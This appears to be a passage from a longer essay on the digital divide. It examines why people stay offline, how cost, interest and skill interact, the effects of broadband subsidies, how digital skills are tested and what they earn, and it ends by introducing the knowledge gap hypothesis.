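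Broadband reached 11% of Americans at home in September 2001, twice the share of a year before. It was more unequally distributed than internet connections of any kind, with household Gini coefficients of 0.374 and 0.270 respectively, according to the Commerce Department. Van Dijk and Hacker, using slightly earlier figures, found income and education gaps in broadband but thought them smaller than the gaps in access as a whole. The two findings are compatible because, early in a technology's adoption, gaps in percentage points are small even though relative inequality is large. Neither finding could show how evenly broadband would eventually spread. The Consumer Federation of America complained in *Expanding the Digital Divide and Falling Behind on Broadband* (2004) that officials had in effect declared the problem solved with *A Nation Online*.

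A quarter of a century later, home broadband is the strongest American case for stratification in access. Pew still finds a 35-point gap in adoption between its lowest and highest income groups, and the national rate has stalled. This looks more like adoption levelling off at a lower rate among poorer people than like a delay in their catching up. But the technology that counts as access may also have changed again, with some people dropping or skipping home broadband because a phone does enough for them. Adoption figures alone cannot distinguish these people from those who cannot afford anything else.

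## Why people stay offline

Survey researchers have been asking people for decades why they are offline. But some people who say they don't want the internet may say so because they have no prospect of getting it. Researchers then count them as uninterested, although a cheap connection might change their minds.

### What non-users say

In 2000 NTIA asked American households that owned a computer but had never gone online at home why they had not. Van Dijk's *A theory of the digital divide* (2013) reports the reasons Dutch non-users gave in 2011. Pew Research Center's *Offline Adults* covers the 15% of American adults who used neither the internet nor email in May 2013. *Switched Off* (Cao and Goldberg, 2022) presents NTIA's 2021 figures for the 24 million households that did not use the internet at home.

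| Who answered | No interest or need | Cost | Skill or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US households with a computer, never online, 2000 | 31% | 17% | 6% |
| Dutch non-users, 2011 | 47% no interest, 22% no need | not a leading reason | 15%, and 26% felt too old |
| US adults not using the internet or email, 2013 | 34% | 19% | 32% |
| US households not using the internet at home, 2021 | 58% | 18% | no separate figure |

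The American figures count only each person's main reason. The Dutch figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons. Lack of interest comes first in every row, and few non-users seemed open to persuasion. Only 8% of the non-users in Pew's survey wanted to start using the internet, and the Dutch non-users were about as reluctant. Van Dijk calls such people "want nots".

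Among households that owned a computer but had no internet access in 2000, the leading reason for staying offline was cost for those with incomes below $20,000 and "don't want it" for those above. These households made up only 8.7 million of the 61.6 million without internet access. Most of the others had no computer, so cost was probably a bigger obstacle for them. Households that had once been online most often said they had stopped because they no longer owned a computer (17%), and another 10% had one that needed repair.

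According to the Benton Institute's *Unplugged*, the share of offline American households that were uninterested in the internet grew from 39% in 2009 to 58% in 2017. This share can grow even if nobody loses interest, because as people who want the internet get it, those who don't want it make up more of those still offline. Between 2017 and 2021 the share stayed at 58% while the number of offline households fell from about 28 million to 24 million, so the number of uninterested households fell by more than 2 million.

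### How the question affects the answer

Other surveys found that cost was the main reason. In *Measuring the Gap*, a paper for the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, an advocacy group, Horrigan (2020) attributed the difference to NTIA's method. NTIA's interviewers asked an open question and assigned each reply to a single category. Pew's 2015 survey, which Horrigan had helped to design, gave people without home broadband a list of reasons, let them choose several and then asked which was the most important. Of these people, 59% chose the monthly fee as a reason and 33% said it was the most important one. Some 43% gave three or more reasons.

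A single "main reason" for staying offline is misleading when several obstacles work together. Suppose internet service costs $50 a month and a retired couple would get $20 worth of use from it. They won't subscribe if a discount alone lowers the price to $30, or if a course alone teaches them to do more online and raises the value to $40. With both, they will. If an interviewer asked them beforehand for their main reason, they could truthfully say that the internet costs too much, that they don't need it or that they don't know how to use it.

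A reply to Horrigan's paper, summarised in the Benton Institute's *"Relevance" and "Price" as Determinants of Internet Non-Adoption*, points out that the recent surveys he relied on no longer let people answer that they were not interested. That is a serious flaw in a survey meant to weigh price against interest, but not all his evidence has it. A 2017 California survey did offer "lack of interest", and 22% chose it as their main reason, against 34% for the cost or the lack of a device. Cost was not far ahead even in Pew's later results. By 2019 only 21% gave the monthly fee as their main reason, slightly fewer than the 23% who said a smartphone did everything they needed. Cost comes first that year only if one adds the price of a computer to the fee.

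NTIA has since changed its method, and in 2021 its interviewers read out all the possible answers. The share citing no need or interest was still 58%, the same as in 2017, so the open question cannot have been the main cause of the disagreement. A better explanation is that NTIA and Pew ask different people. NTIA asks only households in which nobody uses the internet at home, even on a phone. Pew puts its broadband question to everyone without a home broadband subscription. Pew would therefore ask Rosa, who has a phone and a prepaid data plan, but NTIA would not.

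In Pew's 2013 survey, adults who did not use the internet at all mostly said they didn't want it, while money mattered more to those who used it but not at home. Only 19% of the first group gave price as their main reason. In the second group, 42% gave a financial reason, such as having no computer or having a cheaper option elsewhere.

"No interest" is also a very broad answer. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in its *Comments to the NTIA Regarding the Ongoing Internet Use Survey* (2023) that it lumps together people who might need different kinds of help. The 2015 survey separated "don't need" from "not interested", and "can't afford" from "not worth" the cost, according to NTIA's *Digitally Unconnected in the U.S.* NTIA's draft survey for November 2025 combines the first pair again but keeps the second pair apart. It also asks for every reason that applies before asking for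 the most important one. Even so, people could choose "not worth the cost" because the price is high or because they have a low opinion of the internet, and the retired couple could choose it for both reasons.

### Types of non-user

Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, and her colleagues sorted non-users in the early 2000s by whether they had ever used the internet and whether they were offline by choice.

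| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | Excluded |
| Used it and stopped | Rejectors | Expelled |

It is useful to separate former users from people who have never been online because former users are more likely to cite cost. According to Next TV's *Digital Divide Persists Largely Due to Price, NTIA Finds*, 31% of offline households that had once had home internet said they could not afford it, compared with 20% of those that had never had it. A discount might bring many former users back, since they already know what the internet offers.

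It is harder to tell who is offline by choice, because people may come to dislike what they cannot have. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox sincerely dislikes the grapes, but because he cannot reach them, so his dislike is not evidence that he is better off without them. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from changes of mind that come from learning or experience. An adaptive preference should reverse when the option becomes available, and reverse again if the option disappears.

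Van Dijk uses the term "net-evaders" for people who refuse to use the internet whether or not they have the means, and he includes managers who have others handle their email. For example, a retired manager who has never used email might once have had his secretary print out his messages, and might now have his daughter read and answer them. If he can afford a connection, his lack of interest is not a response to its price, and free broadband would not change it. Wyatt would class him as a resister.

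A man who dislikes email and chooses to stay offline may still get many of the internet's benefits through his daughter. Many other non-users get similar help. In Pew's 2013 survey, 44% of offline adults had asked a friend or relative to look something up or complete a task online for them. The man may never have had to learn to use the internet, and he may dislike email partly because he would be bad at it. His choice is comfortable only while someone else goes online for him. If his daughter moved away, he might ask for lessons or he might be stuck.

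Suppose a mother on a low income who has never been online tells an interviewer that the internet is useless. If we take her at her word, she is a resister, like the manager. But if she could not afford a connection anyway, she might be one of the excluded. A researcher cannot use Wyatt's scheme to classify her without already knowing whether her refusal is voluntary.

Elster's idea suggests testing her answer by offering her a connection she can afford and someone to show her how to use it. If she still declines, the best explanation is that she meant what she said. If she accepts and comes to value it, her earlier answer may have been an adaptive preference. She may also not have known what the internet could do for her, or she may have wanted it all along and been embarrassed to talk about money. Taking the connection away would help to separate these explanations. She would miss it if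 she had learned what it was good for, but would go back to calling it useless if her preferences adapt to her circumstances. Researchers should not disconnect her to find out, but people lose their connections often enough that researchers could interview them afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that people like her are common. Horrigan cites interviews by Michael Haight and Anabel Quan-Haase, who found that "not interested" often meant that the service cost too much or that the person had few digital skills. Cao and Goldberg found that households that reported no need for or interest in the internet had significantly lower incomes than households online. This is consistent with poverty discouraging people from wanting the internet, but retired people also tend to have low incomes, and almost half of the offline adults in Pew's 2013 survey were 65 or older, so age could explain part of the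 pattern.

### What non-subscribers would pay

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of "not interested" by asking directly what people would pay. In 2021 NTIA asked offline households at what monthly price, if any, they would buy home internet service. Cao and Goldberg's *New Analysis Shows Offline Households Are Willing to Pay $10-a-Month on Average* (2022) reports that three in four answered zero or "none". Among households that mainly cited cost, 54% answered zero, and the group's average price was $16. Among those that cited no need or interest, 83% answered zero, and the average was $6.

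Only 17% of the uninterested group would pay something, compared with 46% of the "too expensive" group, but the uninterested group was so much larger that its share comes to more households, about 2.4 million compared with about 2 million. A programme aimed only at people who complain about the price would therefore miss more than half of these potential customers. Dividing the average amount each group would pay by the share willing to pay anything gives about $35 a month in both groups. The stated reason therefore helps to predict whether a household would pay, but apparently not how much.

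The zeros are harder to interpret, because a zero can mean either that a household sees no value in the internet or that it has no money to spare for it. NTIA instructs interviewers to enter a zero for "none", so someone who would accept a free connection and someone who would refuse one can get the same code.

*The willingness to pay for broadband of non-adopters in the U.S.* (Carare, McGovern and colleagues, 2015) found much the same in a large survey. About two-thirds of households without broadband said they would not consider subscribing at any price. The rest appeared to exaggerate what they would pay, particularly at the high end, which is a reason to distrust the $35 as well. After correcting for the exaggeration, Carare and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut would raise the number of subscribers by 0.62%, not the 0.95% implied by the raw answers. A 10% increase in subscribers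 would take a price cut of about 15%.

If a broadband provider cut prices by 15% for everyone and gained 10% more customers, its revenue would fall by about 6%, before counting the cost of serving the new customers. Providers therefore have little commercial reason to lower prices for everyone to reach people who are still offline. A discount limited to people who would not otherwise subscribe makes more commercial sense.

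### What people did when the price fell

Comcast, the American cable company, introduced a discount of that kind, called Internet Essentials, as a condition of a merger that regulators approved in 2011. The plan cost $9.95 a month and included training in digital skills and the option to buy a computer for under $150. At first it was open only to families that had a child eligible for free school lunches and had not had Comcast broadband in the previous 90 days.

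By mid-2015 Comcast had made 500,000 connections under the scheme and said that 90% of its customers had not previously had broadband at home. Some of them would have subscribed anyway as the internet spread. Rosston and Wallsten (2020), in *Increasing Low-Income Broadband Adoption Through Private Incentives*, allowed for this by comparing the growth in subscriptions among eligible families in Comcast's territory with the growth among similar families served by other cable companies. They estimated that about 66% of the scheme's subscribers were a true increase. (Comcast supports the institute that Wallsten heads but provided no data or help for the study.)

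Rosston and Wallsten's data also give a rough estimate of the discount's reach. About 9.6 million American households met the criteria in 2015, and Comcast's network covered 35% of the population. If eligible families were spread evenly, about 3.4 million of them could have signed up. The 500,000 connections are about 15% of that number, and the true increase is about 10% of it. Many of the other families already had broadband, so neither figure is the share of offline families that the discount persuaded. The estimate suggests that a price of $10 a month persuaded a substantial minority to sign up, but many others did not.

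The economist George Zuo studied how Comcast's discount affected employment. According to the American Economic Association's *Expanding broadband access* (2021), he compared low-income households with and without a school-age child, before and after the discount launched, in areas with and without Comcast. This method removes the effect of anything that changed for all poor parents or for everyone in Comcast's territory. The estimate could still be wrong if something else changed only for poor parents in those areas.

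In *Wired and Hired*, Zuo found that internet use rose substantially where the discount was available. The discount also raised the chance that an eligible person had a job by nearly one percentage point, and incomes rose by over 1%. Each household that enrolled gained about $2,202, more than four times the estimated cost of the service. At least some of these families, then, had been offline even though the internet could be useful to them.

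The employment result warrants some caution. If only about 15% of eligible families enrolled, an average gain of nearly one percentage point implies a gain of six or seven points among those who did, a large effect for a cheap connection. It is also unclear how the connection helped, since Rosston and Wallsten found that eligible people in Comcast's territory were no more likely than others to apply for jobs online.

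Other discounts attracted far fewer people. The Federal Communications Commission ran 14 trials with broadband companies to test combinations of price, speed and outreach on people who had recently been without broadband. Outside Puerto Rico, according to Rosston and Wallsten, the companies signed up only about a tenth of the subscribers they had expected. American Action Forum's *Is Cost Really Stopping Consumers From Getting Broadband* gives the total as 8,634 and argues that policy should rely more on education about the value of broadband. The low numbers suggest that a discount alone is often not enough, but too few people took part for the trials to test properly whether education works better.

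The federal Affordable Connectivity Program was much larger. From the start of 2022 it paid up to $30 a month towards the internet bills of low-income households, and more on tribal lands. About 23 million households had enrolled by early 2024, when it stopped taking applications. Congress did not renew its funding, and the programme ended on 1 June 2024.

Goldberg (2024), in *New NTIA Data Show 13 Million More Internet Users in the U.S.*, reports that internet use among people with household incomes below $25,000 rose from 69% in 2021 to 73% in 2023, while the subsidy was running. Use in the whole population also rose, from 80% to 83%, so the subsidy cannot account for all of the increase among low-income people.

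The available figures don't show millions of households losing internet access when the subsidy ended, as they should if those households had been online only because of it. Briefly's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* cites Pew figures showing that 57% of the lowest income group had home broadband in 2023 and 2024, 54% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. A change of three points could be sampling error. Telecompetitor's *Eight Million Americans Still Offline* reports that the number of households with no internet connection fell from 10.2 million in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2024. That number would have roughly doubled if a third of the enrolled households had lost all service.

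The 2024 count comes from a Census Bureau survey that runs all year, so it includes several months when the subsidy was still available. It also treats a mobile data plan as a connection, so a family that cancelled its broadband but kept mobile data would still count as connected. Still, most recipients seem to have kept some kind of service. Some had been paying for it before the subsidy began, and others may have moved to a cheaper plan or spent less on something else. For them, the programme made the internet easier to afford but did not determine whether they had it. The November 2025 draft of NTIA's survey includes a question about whether a household temporarily lost its home connection in the past six months because it had difficulty paying, which should show some of the hardship that annual totals miss.

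### How far price, interest and skill explain non-use

Price explains more about who has home broadband than about who uses the internet at all. It is the main reason about a fifth of fully offline American households stay offline, and a contributing reason for more. It matters most to poor families with children and to people who had a connection and lost it. The Comcast result is the best evidence for this because it is based on what families did rather than what they said. In the Netherlands in 2011, price was not among the leading reasons for staying offline.

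People most often say they stay offline because they are not interested, and for many this is probably true. But in 2021, about one in six of the "uninterested" American households named a price at which they would buy internet service. The data do not show how many more would accept a free connection, because of how NTIA recorded prices of zero.

Lack of skill is probably a more important reason than the surveys suggest. NTIA's 2025 draft lists nine specific reasons for not using the internet at home, and not knowing how is not one of them. Someone who finds computers confusing would have to choose "other" or say that they aren't interested. In 2013, Pew counted difficulty as a category and found it almost as common as lack of interest. 17% of offline adults said they could start using the internet on their own, and 63% said they would need help.

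The three causes also reinforce one another. *Toward a Multifaceted Model of Internet Access for Understanding Digital Divides* (2015), based on a representative Dutch sample, found that motivation and material access still matter after people get online, and recommends that governments address equipment, skills and use together. For the mother who calls the internet useless, that would mean a low price and someone to sit beside her while she learns. The manager needs only the help, and he may not want it. Neither can reliably say how well they would do online, because people who have never used the internet can only guess at their ability, and Pew asked for their opinion rather than testing them.

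## Digital skills and how they are measured

Researchers can measure people's digital skills by asking how skilled they are or by setting them tasks. Asking takes much less time. When two Dutch researchers tested 109 internet users in 2007, each session took two hours to run and at least two more to analyse. Most national figures therefore come from questionnaires.

### Four kinds of skill

In *Measuring Digital Skills* (2008), Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk divided what van Dijk had called skills access into four parts and wrote test tasks for each.

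- Operational skills are the ability to work a browser, a search engine and an online form. One task was to open a brochure on the tax administration's website and save it in a particular folder.
- Formal skills are the ability to find one's way among links, menus and windows without getting lost. One task was to go to the home page of a site that had opened in a new window, then return to the first site in the old window.
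- Information skills are the ability to choose where to search, word the search, pick out useful results and judge their sources. One task was to find out which document a person needs to replace a stolen passport.
- Strategic skills are the ability to use what one finds to reach a goal. One task was to work out which of three political parties best matched a set of views on nuclear energy, child care allowance and dual nationality.

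Operational and formal skills are medium-related, because they concern the technology itself, while information and strategic skills are content-related. Rosa would need operational skills to attach a payslip to the housing form, and information skills to find out whether the payslip counts as proof of income.

The line between information and strategic skills is harder to draw. In the 2007 test, participants imagined being 25 and earning €1,275 a month before tax in a factory. They needed information skills to find out whether they were entitled to more, and strategic skills to work out what they could gain financially if they were. Van Deursen and van Dijk's definition of strategic skills ends with getting the benefit, which mixes a skill with its result. A worker could do everything right and the employer could still refuse to pay. The testers avoided this problem by marking only whether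 people reached the correct answer.

### Hargittai's search tasks

Hargittai introduced the idea of a second-level divide with a test she ran in 2001 in a suburban county of New Jersey. She drew a random sample of adults who used the web at least once a month for more than email, and 54 took part. They came to a university office and used whichever common browser they preferred. Hargittai sat behind them, gave no hints and set no time limit.

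| What people had to find | Share who found it | Average time for those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Music to listen to online | 94% | 1.6 minutes |
| Tax forms | 94% | 2.5 minutes |
| Local cultural events | 87% | 2.2 minutes |
| Art by children | 85% | 2.1 minutes |
| A site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion | 61% | 3.8 minutes |

Half of the participants completed all five tasks, and ten completed three or fewer. Even among the 27 who completed all five, total times ranged from 2.5 to 30.3 minutes.

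With so few people, sampling error alone could move the 61% by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The sample was also unusually privileged. The county was one of the richest in the country, its poorest neighbourhoods were outside the study area, and 40% of the participants had a graduate degree. A national sample would probably have done worse.

Hargittai counted speed as part of skill. This is reasonable for a task like finding a tax form, but less suitable for a medical question, because a person who checks a second source will take longer and may get a better answer.

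### The Dutch performance tests

*Rethinking Internet skills* (van Deursen, van Dijk and Peters, 2011) combined three Dutch tests with 306 participants in all. The 2007 test had 109 participants and used government websites. The 2008 test also had 109 and used leisure tasks, such as finding the cheapest way to spend a week in London. The 2009–10 test had 88 and used health tasks. Each test contained eight operational tasks, four formal, three information and two strategic. Every task had a single correct answer. Most assignments had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes, and the longest allowed up to half an hour.

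The health results come from van Deursen and van Dijk's *Internet Skills Performance Tests*.

| Average share of tasks completed | Government tasks, 109 people | Health tasks, 88 people | All three tests, 306 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| Formal | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| Information | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Strategic | 22% | 35% | 30% |

People were much better at operating the internet than at getting what they needed from it, which could have serious consequences. In a health task from one test, a friend advises someone with signs of Lyme disease to start antiviral medicine at once. Bacteria cause Lyme disease, so the medicine would not work. Discovering this took information skills, and participants completed only half of the test's information tasks.

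The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the percentages also depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks. The London trip task required a flight, a hotel and transport to and from the airport, and one mistake could make the whole answer wrong, even though booking the second-cheapest flight outside a laboratory would have cost only a few euros more.

The rates also don't describe the Dutch population. The researchers left out people who did not use the internet at least monthly for more than email (roughly 20% of people), and they recruited about equal numbers from each age group and level of education. Between 19% and 32% of the people they invited agreed to come. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the overall rates. Participants also worked alone, although 44% of those in the health test said they normally had help from family, friends or colleagues.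 Rosa would fail such a test even if her niece always filled in her forms for her.

### Age, experience and education

In the combined Dutch results, older participants were much worse at operating the browser but hardly worse at finding and using information with it. Age had a correlation of −0.52 with operational skills and −0.43 with formal skills, but only −0.04 with information skills and −0.07 with strategic skills. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which one measure falls as the other rises.)

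That is surprising, because nobody can search the web without using a browser. Van Deursen and colleagues examined it with a path analysis, a statistical model that separates the direct link between two variables from indirect links through other variables. They measured every variable in standard deviations, which show how widely people's results are spread; for age, one standard deviation was about 17 years.

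When two people have the same education and internet experience but one is 17 years older, the older person's medium-related skills (using the technology itself) are on average 0.67 standard deviations lower. Each standard deviation drop in medium-related skills lowers content-related skills (finding and using information) by 0.77 standard deviations, so the age difference lowers content-related skills by 0.67 × 0.77, or about 0.52, through this route. If both people had the same medium-related skills, the older person's content-related skills would be 0.37 higher. The net difference is 0.37 − 0.52, or −0.15, because older people's difficulty with the technology outweighs their advantage in finding and using information.

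The most likely reason for the advantage is that older people know more about subjects such as tax, illness and employment. A computer course would not necessarily put them ahead of the young. Older people who were already good with browsers in 2008 may have been unusually capable in other ways that a course would not teach. The researchers also recruited people so that age and education were almost unrelated. Outside the study, older people tend to have had less schooling, which would lower their results.

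Education's total effect on content-related skills was 0.75, five times the effect of age. Gender made no significant difference in the Dutch tests or in Hargittai's. It is hard to draw conclusions about education from Hargittai's results because only eight participants lacked a degree once she had excluded current students. Those eight did slightly better than the college graduates, but they were also younger.

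In the Dutch model, people who had been online for more years had slightly better medium-related skills, but the hours they spent online each week made no significant difference. Neither measure was directly linked to content-related skills. Van Deursen and colleagues conclude that content-related skills do not grow with experience. They suggest that once people find a method that more or less works, they keep repeating the same mistakes unless someone points them out.

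This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they gained experience. Their participants had also been online for eight or nine years on average, so the tests could show little about beginners. In Hargittai's sample, people in their first two years online completed 3.2 of the five tasks on average, while those with three to six years and those with seven or more both completed 4.5. The beginners were over ten years older on average, which explains some of the difference. After the early years, people with more experience were faster but no more successful. Practice probably helps people learn to find things at first, but stops helping fairly soon.

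If so, a gap in content-related skills will not close just because everyone has been online for a long time. The gap may also affect what people choose to do online, but that is a separate question.

### Tests compared with self-ratings

Questionnaires about skill are often crude. *Returns to ICT Skills* (Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold, 2020) cites the British Skills Survey, which let workers describe their computer skills as simple, moderate, complex or advanced. To answer accurately, a worker would have to know how skilled everyone else is. A programmer surrounded by better programmers might choose "moderate", while a less skilled office worker who helps colleagues with the printer might choose "advanced".

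Self-ratings misstate the skill gaps between groups if some groups exaggerate more than others, which can happen when they differ in confidence. Eszter Hargittai and Steven Shafer found in 2006 that men and women differed little in their tested ability to find things online, although women rated themselves lower. Researchers using only self-ratings would have mistaken what was mostly a gender difference in confidence for one in skill.

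A compromise is to ask people what they do rather than how good they are. In *Modeling Traditional Literacy, Internet Skills and Internet Usage* (2014), van Deursen and van Dijk used 21 questions of this kind, which they had checked against performance tests. This is better than asking people to rate themselves, but it may still blur the differences between skills. Among their 1,008 Dutch respondents, the correlation between operational and information skills was 0.59, compared with 0.34 in the performance tests. The correlation between information and strategic skills was 0.73, compared with 0.37 in the tests. People who feel generally competent may answer every question favourably, which would make the skills appear more alike than they are.

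The low correlations in the performance tests may also reflect the small number of tasks. There were only three information tasks and two strategic ones, so a lucky guess or a bad moment could change a person's score considerably, which weakens any correlation. But the results also give less support for treating "content-related skills" as a single ability than for treating "medium-related skills" as one. Operational and formal skills were closely correlated, at 0.67, while information and strategic skills were no more closely related to each other than to the medium-related skills.

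### What current surveys measure

The most regularly quoted figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 93% of people in the EU used the internet at least weekly in 2025, but 40% lacked basic digital skills. The Netherlands had the highest share of people with at least basic skills, at 84%. The EU's target for 2030 is 80%, but EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* gives an official forecast of 68.5%.

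Eurostat infers digital skills from what people say they have done, not from a test. It asks about five areas: information, communication, creating content, safety and problem solving (Cedefop, *Adults (16-74 year-olds) with at least basic digital skills (%)*). People need at least one activity in every area to count as having basic skills, so a retired engineer who has had no recent reason to create anything on a computer would count as lacking them. A man who looked up his symptoms and believed the first result could still get credit for an information activity. The 40% counted as lacking basic skills are best understood as people who report a narrow use of digital technology.

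The Dutch figure depends heavily on the method. In the 2009–10 health test, only 28% of participants completed all the operational tasks, and 13% completed all the information tasks. Dutch people may well have improved since then, but doing one thing in each of five areas is also much easier than getting every task right.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest test of adults in their own homes, the Survey of Adult Skills. The survey's latest round no longer measures digital skill separately, but in the first round, in 2011–12, most participating countries tested "problem solving in technology-rich environments". For example, people had to look through job websites and bookmark those that required no fee or registration, or handle requests for meeting rooms by email and an online booking system. In the 19 countries that Falck and colleagues studied, nearly a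 quarter of adults received no score because they had never used a computer, failed a short check of whether they could use a mouse and scroll, or chose to take the survey on paper.

For the 2023 round, the OECD replaced this part with "adaptive problem solving", alongside literacy and numeracy. Its *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% of adults, on average across member countries, lack even the most basic proficiency in all three. The share of low performers ranges from 7% in Japan to 44% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024). These people would probably struggle with many online tasks, but the figures do not measure digital skill.

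### Whether young people are skilled by upbringing

People often call the young "digital natives" and assume that growing up with the technology has made them good at using it. If that were true, the skills problem would largely disappear as older generations died.

Hargittai's results seem to support the idea that younger people have stronger digital skills. All three of her teenage participants completed every task, and people in their twenties took 8 minutes on average, compared with 14 for people in their forties. In Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age*, 70% of people aged 16 to 24 had at least basic digital skills in 2023, but only 28% of those aged 65 to 74.

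In the 2007 Dutch tests, people under 30 did best on operational and formal tasks but had no such lead on information and strategic ones. A teenager may move between windows easily and still not know what to search for when an employer underpays her.

Growing up with digital technology also explains Eurostat's age pattern less well than it first appears to. In 2023, people aged 25 to 34 had the same rate as those aged 16 to 24, although the younger group had grown up with smartphones and much of the older group had not. In 2025 the rate for the youngest group was 74.6%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026), so about a quarter fell short of a fairly low standard. The rate was 92.1% in Denmark and 63.9% in Cyprus. Young people in both countries have grown up with the internet, so something else must account for most of the difference.

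The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) gives stronger evidence because it tests pupils on computers, usually in their eighth year of school. In 2023, 43% of pupils in the participating EU countries did not reach its basic level. Growing up with digital technology seems to make people comfortable operating it, but many still need someone to teach them how to search and judge what they find.

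### Whether digital skill is just literacy

Much of what people do online is reading, and education is the best predictor of content-related skill. A sceptic could therefore argue that "digital skill" is a new name for general literacy. On that view, courses in digital skills teach the wrong thing, and schools should concentrate on reading.

The first round of the OECD's adult skills survey offers some support for the view that digital skill is largely literacy. People's scores for digital problem solving had a correlation of 0.78 with their literacy scores, so either score accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. But literacy and numeracy had an even higher correlation, 0.82, and few people would say that numeracy is just a form of literacy. A high correlation shows that the same people tend to be good at both, but they can still be separate skills that people learn in different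 ways.

Van Deursen and van Dijk's 2014 survey found a much weaker relationship between literacy and digital skills. Literacy had a correlation of 0.01 with operational skills, 0.20 with formal skills, 0.18 with information skills and 0.09 with strategic skills. These figures are probably too low, because the survey measured literacy by asking people to rate their own trouble with things like reading a telephone bill, and it recruited from an online panel, which people who read badly are unlikely to join. The lack of a link with operational skills is still plausible, since a person can learn to recognise buttons and icons without reading well.

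A better way to separate digital skills from literacy and numeracy is to find something that changes one but not the other. Falck and colleagues cite a Romanian voucher scheme for home computers that improved children's computer skills but had no effect on their school results in reading and mathematics, or even lowered them. In Falck and colleagues' own data, places that could get broadband early had higher digital scores, but their literacy and numeracy scores were no higher than their digital scores would predict. This evidence is weaker than the Romanian result because adjusting for digital scores also removes much of the variation in literacy.

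People can gain medium-related skills without becoming better readers, so the sceptic is wrong about those. The objection is stronger for information and strategic skills. Someone who cannot follow an official letter on paper will not follow it on a screen, and a course on using a browser will not help much. But a good reader who has never had to choose between fifty search results still has to learn how.

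### What digital skills earn

Workers with better digital skills earn more, but that alone does not show that the skills raise their pay. In 1997 the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found that German workers who used pencils at work had a wage advantage similar to that of computer users. Pencils do not raise productivity enough to explain that advantage. Office workers use both pencils and computers, and they earn more for other reasons.

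Falck and colleagues tried to get round the problem with the OECD's 2011–12 data on almost 54,000 workers. They used old telephone networks as a source of differences in digital skills that should not have affected pay in any other way. Early broadband ran over telephone lines, so countries with more lines in 1996 generally got it sooner. It improved skills most among people who were then starting work or university and were 35 to 44 when the OECD tested them. Younger people had still been children, and older people were slower to take up the internet. The researchers could therefore check whether the age group whose skills had gained most from early broadband also had unusually high wages.

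They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in digital skills raises wages by 23.6%. One standard deviation is a very large increase in skill, about twice what pupils gain between lower and upper secondary school. A more realistic comparison is between the average American worker, who scored 285 points, and the average Japanese worker, who scored 299. Closing that gap would raise the American's wages by about 8%, roughly as much as an extra year of schooling.

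A second estimate used the layout of Germany's telephone network. Lines longer than about 4,200 metres could carry calls but not early broadband, and planners had chosen the exchange sites in the 1960s, when line length did not matter. Decades later, people in municipalities beyond that limit had lower digital skills. From this difference, Falck and colleagues calculated a return of 30.6% per standard deviation of digital skills. However, only 13 of the 204 municipalities were beyond the limit, and they were mostly rural.

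The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. An earlier version of the paper, by Falck, Heimisch and Wiederhold (2016), put the international return at 8% per standard deviation. If both versions used the same definition of the standard deviation, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The later estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance under one reasonable way of calculating its uncertainty. Both methods also rely on the assumption that early broadband raised wages only through skills. The researchers tested several other routes, such as more productive firms and better job searches, and found that none explained the result, but they could not rule out every alternative.

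In a randomised experiment, Robert Fairlie and Peter Bahr followed disadvantaged American community-college students for seven years after some of them received free computers in 2006. They found no effect of computer skills on earnings. The experiment does not refute the larger study, because these students were at the start of their careers and the researchers relied on self-reported skills. But it suggests that a modest improvement in computer skills may not raise a young worker's pay.

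The way skills raise wages may help explain the difference. Falck and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the gain comes from people getting into better-paid occupations, which involve more problem solving and less routine or manual work. Among people in the same occupation, the return to digital skills was close to zero. On this evidence, better digital skills would raise Rosa's pay little if she remained a cleaner, but she would gain if they helped her get an office job. Training every cleaner would raise pay by as much only if there were enough office jobs for all of them.

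## Socio-economic status and what people do online

People with the same connection and skills can still use the internet for quite different things. Researchers expected these uses to vary with education and income, partly because they had seen a similar pattern with newspapers.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. According to this hypothesis, when the mass media give a subject more coverage, people of higher socio-economic status learn about it faster than others, so the difference in knowledge grows even if everyone learns something. They measured status by education and limited the hypothesis to science and public affairs. They did not expect it to hold for subjects with a special audience, such as sport or lawn care.

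They gave five reasons why the gap should grow:

- Educated people tend to read and understand better.
- They already know more about the subject, so they notice a news item and can make sense of it.
- They have more people to discuss it with.
- They choose to read about such subjects more often, and everyone tends to remember what fits their existing beliefs.
- Science and politics appeared mostly in print, which educated people used more, and newspapers dropped a subject once it was no longer news.

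The last reason matters most for whether the gap closes. Slower learners could catch up if newspapers kept repeating a story, but Tichenor and colleagues thought coverage usually fades before that happens.

Tichenor and colleagues' most striking evidence came from opinion polls about space travel. In 1949 fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans believed that people would soon reach the moon. By 1965 more than 80% did, compared with 38% of those with only a grade-school education. But the gap would also have widened at first if the belief had spread along the same S-curve in both groups and started later among the less educated. The polls stopped four years before the moon landing, which the researchers were sure had spread the belief widely.

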